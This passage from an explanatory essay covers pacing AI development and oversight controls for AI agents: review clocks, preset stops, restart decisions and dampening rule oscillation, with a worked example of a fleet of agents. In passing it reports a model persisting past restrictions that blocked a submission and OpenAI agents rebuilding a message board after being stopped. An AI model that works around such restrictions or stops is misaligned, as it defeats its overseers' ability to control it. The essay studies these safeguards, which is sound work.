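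Checkpoints every 20 minutes would have given a reviewer at least two chances to step in, but only if the reviewer recognised what the model was doing. Earlier models gave up on the submission when the restrictions blocked them. A session length that was safe for a model that gives up easily may therefore be too long for a more persistent one.

### Pacing AI development

Some proposals would slow the development of new models as well as the work of individual agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He says this doesn't mean halting training. He proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes that even an extra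 year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time well.

Amodei's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build the next generation of models. This loop amplifies itself, like the steam in the Chernobyl reactor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legal speed limits on it. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Safety work is exempt.

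To estimate the effect, suppose each generation takes four months, doubles the length of tasks models can complete, and cannot begin until the previous model is available to help.

| Wait before a new model may help | Time per doubling | Doublings in 40 months | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 10 | No limit |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 9 | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 months | 6.7 | 6 |
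| 90 days | 7 months | 5.7 | 4 |

The wait would probably slow progress less than this at present, because people and older models can keep working during it. It would matter more if automation made the rest of the cycle much shorter. Even if an AI system could design and train its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The last column of the table shows this limit.

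A wait makes development safer only if people learn something during it. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have given OpenAI's engineers the roughly two months they needed to understand the network traffic they saw before the Hugging Face attack, but 14 days would not have. Developers can also use a delay to build faster automatic loops. OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks. Soon afterwards, in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to thezvi.

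### Clocks for building and checking

A company could measure whether it is developing models faster than they can be reviewed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish two durations for every new generation of model. The first runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it has fixed beforehand.

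Comparing development time with review time can reveal a backlog. If a model takes four months to build and a single team needs five months to check it, the first model's results arrive five months after it is ready, and the sixth model's arrive ten months after. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready. Only a quicker review or slower development would remove that delay.

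Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat equal times as a threshold for safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. They are more concerned with "review debt", the unresolved questions that a company carries from one model to the next. They therefore want each company to state in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step. They also expect companies to manipulate the clocks, for example by starting the building clock late or defining the review too narrowly, so they want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks. A company could publish the times without slowing down or revealing its models' abilities, which makes this an easy but weak first step.

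### Objections to pacing

A company that slows down loses ground if its rivals don't. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

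Investors add to the pressure. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that AI companies have backed pacing while raising large sums to build more capable systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Companies still have to pay for equipment that sits idle during a delay, although they could use some of it for safety research.

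Companies would each lose less by slowing down if they agreed to do it together, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US government has been more willing to accept outside checks than a slowdown. In September 2026 it signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to his proposal for evaluators.

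Others object that the proposals do too little. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the US lead over China is large enough to make this concern manageable. He adds that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, and that evaluators have so far received less access than the companies promised.

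Enforcement is another problem. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, and that rules for the largest companies could help them exclude smaller ones. The first risk applies to any outer loop, since whoever sets the targets can set them badly. That risk is a reason to let outsiders check the regulator's decisions, but it does not justify leaving the speed of development unlimited.

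### Stopping at a preset level

People often lose time deciding whether a problem is serious enough to justify a stop. A preset stop avoids this delay because someone has made the decision in advance. Stock exchanges use preset stops called circuit breakers. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the day is nearly over. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. A rule can also act earlier, like the one that paused trading for five seconds during the flash crash.

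An agent's operator could set similar limits on spending, deleted files or failed logins. The stop has to trigger before the deviation reaches the tolerance M, because the deviation keeps growing until the stop takes effect. If the deviation doubles every T minutes and stopping takes d minutes, the highest safe threshold is M/2^(d/T).

A stop can also work without detecting anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless the owner renews it. This would stop agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten them. In one survey for a company that sells control tools, 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, though the authors treat the figure as rough.

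Thresholds that are too low cause false alarms. Suppose an operator checks a count every minute, and normal fluctuations in the count follow a bell curve. The table shows how often chance alone would trigger a stop at each threshold, and how much larger a compounding deviation would be when it reached that threshold than when it reached the lowest one.

| Threshold above the average | False alarms | Extra doublings before the stop |
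|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | About two a day | 0 |
| 4 standard deviations | One every three weeks | 0.4 |
| 5 standard deviations | One every six or seven years | 0.7 |

Raising the threshold therefore prevents most false alarms with little downside, as long as the higher level stays well below the tolerance. Real counts often have more extreme values than a bell curve does, so false alarms would be more frequent than those in the table. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less.

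A stop can also change the behaviour it is meant to limit. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that closed its share markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. They closed the markets twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended them. The regulator said investors who expected a halt had hurried to sell before it.

### Restarting the system

Stopping a system takes little judgement compared with restarting it, so it makes sense to give the two decisions to different people. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which lets any worker stop the whole factory without fear of punishment. The decision to restart should come from someone who has time to find the cause of the problem.

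OpenAI's monitor leaves this decision to the user, who knows the task but also wants it finished. If 49 of every 50 pauses are false alarms, a user who always clicks "continue" is right 98% of the time but lets every real fault through. OpenAI could send serious alerts to someone whose work doesn't depend on the agent's progress and let users dismiss minor ones.

Stopping the agents also leaves the deviation at the size it had reached. If people restart the agents without repairing the damage, the next stop will have to come much sooner. If they don't remove the cause, the problem may return, as it did when OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board.

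### When the rules themselves oscillate

Rules that tighten after every incident and loosen after every quiet period also form a feedback loop. Telukunta and colleagues propose one such loop, based on the error budget used in software engineering, where a team may release changes freely until it has used up an agreed amount of failure. In their version, an agent gains autonomy while its budget of bad decisions lasts and loses autonomy as the budget runs out.

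This can work well if the reports are current. Suppose instead that they are two weeks old, and the agents have only two settings, wide and narrow permissions. The weekly number of harmful actions rises by 2 each week under wide permissions and falls by 2 under narrow ones. Managers switch to narrow permissions when the reported number passes 10, and back again when it falls below 10. By the time the reports show 10, the actual number has reached 14. It then falls to 6 before the managers switch back. This cycle repeats indefinitely, every eight weeks. If the reports were four weeks old, the number would swing between 2 and 18 and the cycle would last 16 weeks.

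One remedy is to have several settings and make small changes for small deviations. Another is a minimum dwell time, which is how long a rule must stay in force before anyone may change it again. It should be at least as long as the loop delay, so that people can see the effect of the last change in the figures before making another. This applies Ferrell's move-and-wait method to rule-making. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book that has not been peer reviewed, also treats dwell time and delay together as conditions for stable switching between rules. Emergency stops have to be exempt, because waiting would defeat their purpose. The minimum dwell time matters most for decisions to loosen the rules.

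### One fleet under each measure

Suppose a company uses a fleet of agents to update 200,000 customer accounts. A wrong entry in one account leads the agents to make the same mistake in others, and the number of wrong accounts doubles every 30 minutes. The company can tolerate 1,000 wrong accounts, and its staff need eight hours to notice a problem and stop the agents. In eight hours the number doubles 16 times, so one wrong account becomes 65,536.

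The table shows what each measure would do on its own, assuming that the agents' speed determines how fast mistakes spread and that the staff's delay stays the same.

| Measure | Wrong accounts | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | None until something goes wrong | Whenever a mistake spreads for more than five hours |
| A monitor that removes 90% of the new mistakes it can recognise | One or two | Some correct entries reversed | The monitor doesn't recognise the mistake: 65,536 |
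| Agents work at half speed | 256 | Half the output | Staff take longer than ten hours |
| A checkpoint after every four hours of work, with a one-hour review | 256 | A fifth of the output | The first review misses the mistake: 65,536 at the second |
| An automatic stop at 100 detected wrong accounts, which takes five minutes | 112 | Work lost to false alarms | The count detects only one wrong account in ten: 1,122 |

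Halving the speed is enough here because the staff only have to stop the agents once. To hold the number of wrong accounts steady by continual adjustment, they would need a doubling time of about 17 hours, so the agents would have to work 34 times more slowly.

Combining measures can make up for their separate weaknesses. If the company uses both half speed and checkpoints, a mistake affects at most 16 accounts by the first review. If the reviewer misses it, it affects at most 256 by the second. But the fleet would do only 40% of its original work, so a manager might prefer the monitor and the automatic stop. These protect against a mistake that the monitor doesn't recognise only if the stop relies on separate evidence, such as customer complaints.

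After an automatic stop at 112 wrong accounts, the staff should correct them before restarting. If they don't, and the cause remains, the number of wrong accounts will pass 1,000 in about 95 minutes, instead of the five hours it would take from a single wrong account. If wrong entries trigger payments that nobody can recover, the company still has to block or approve those payments in advance.
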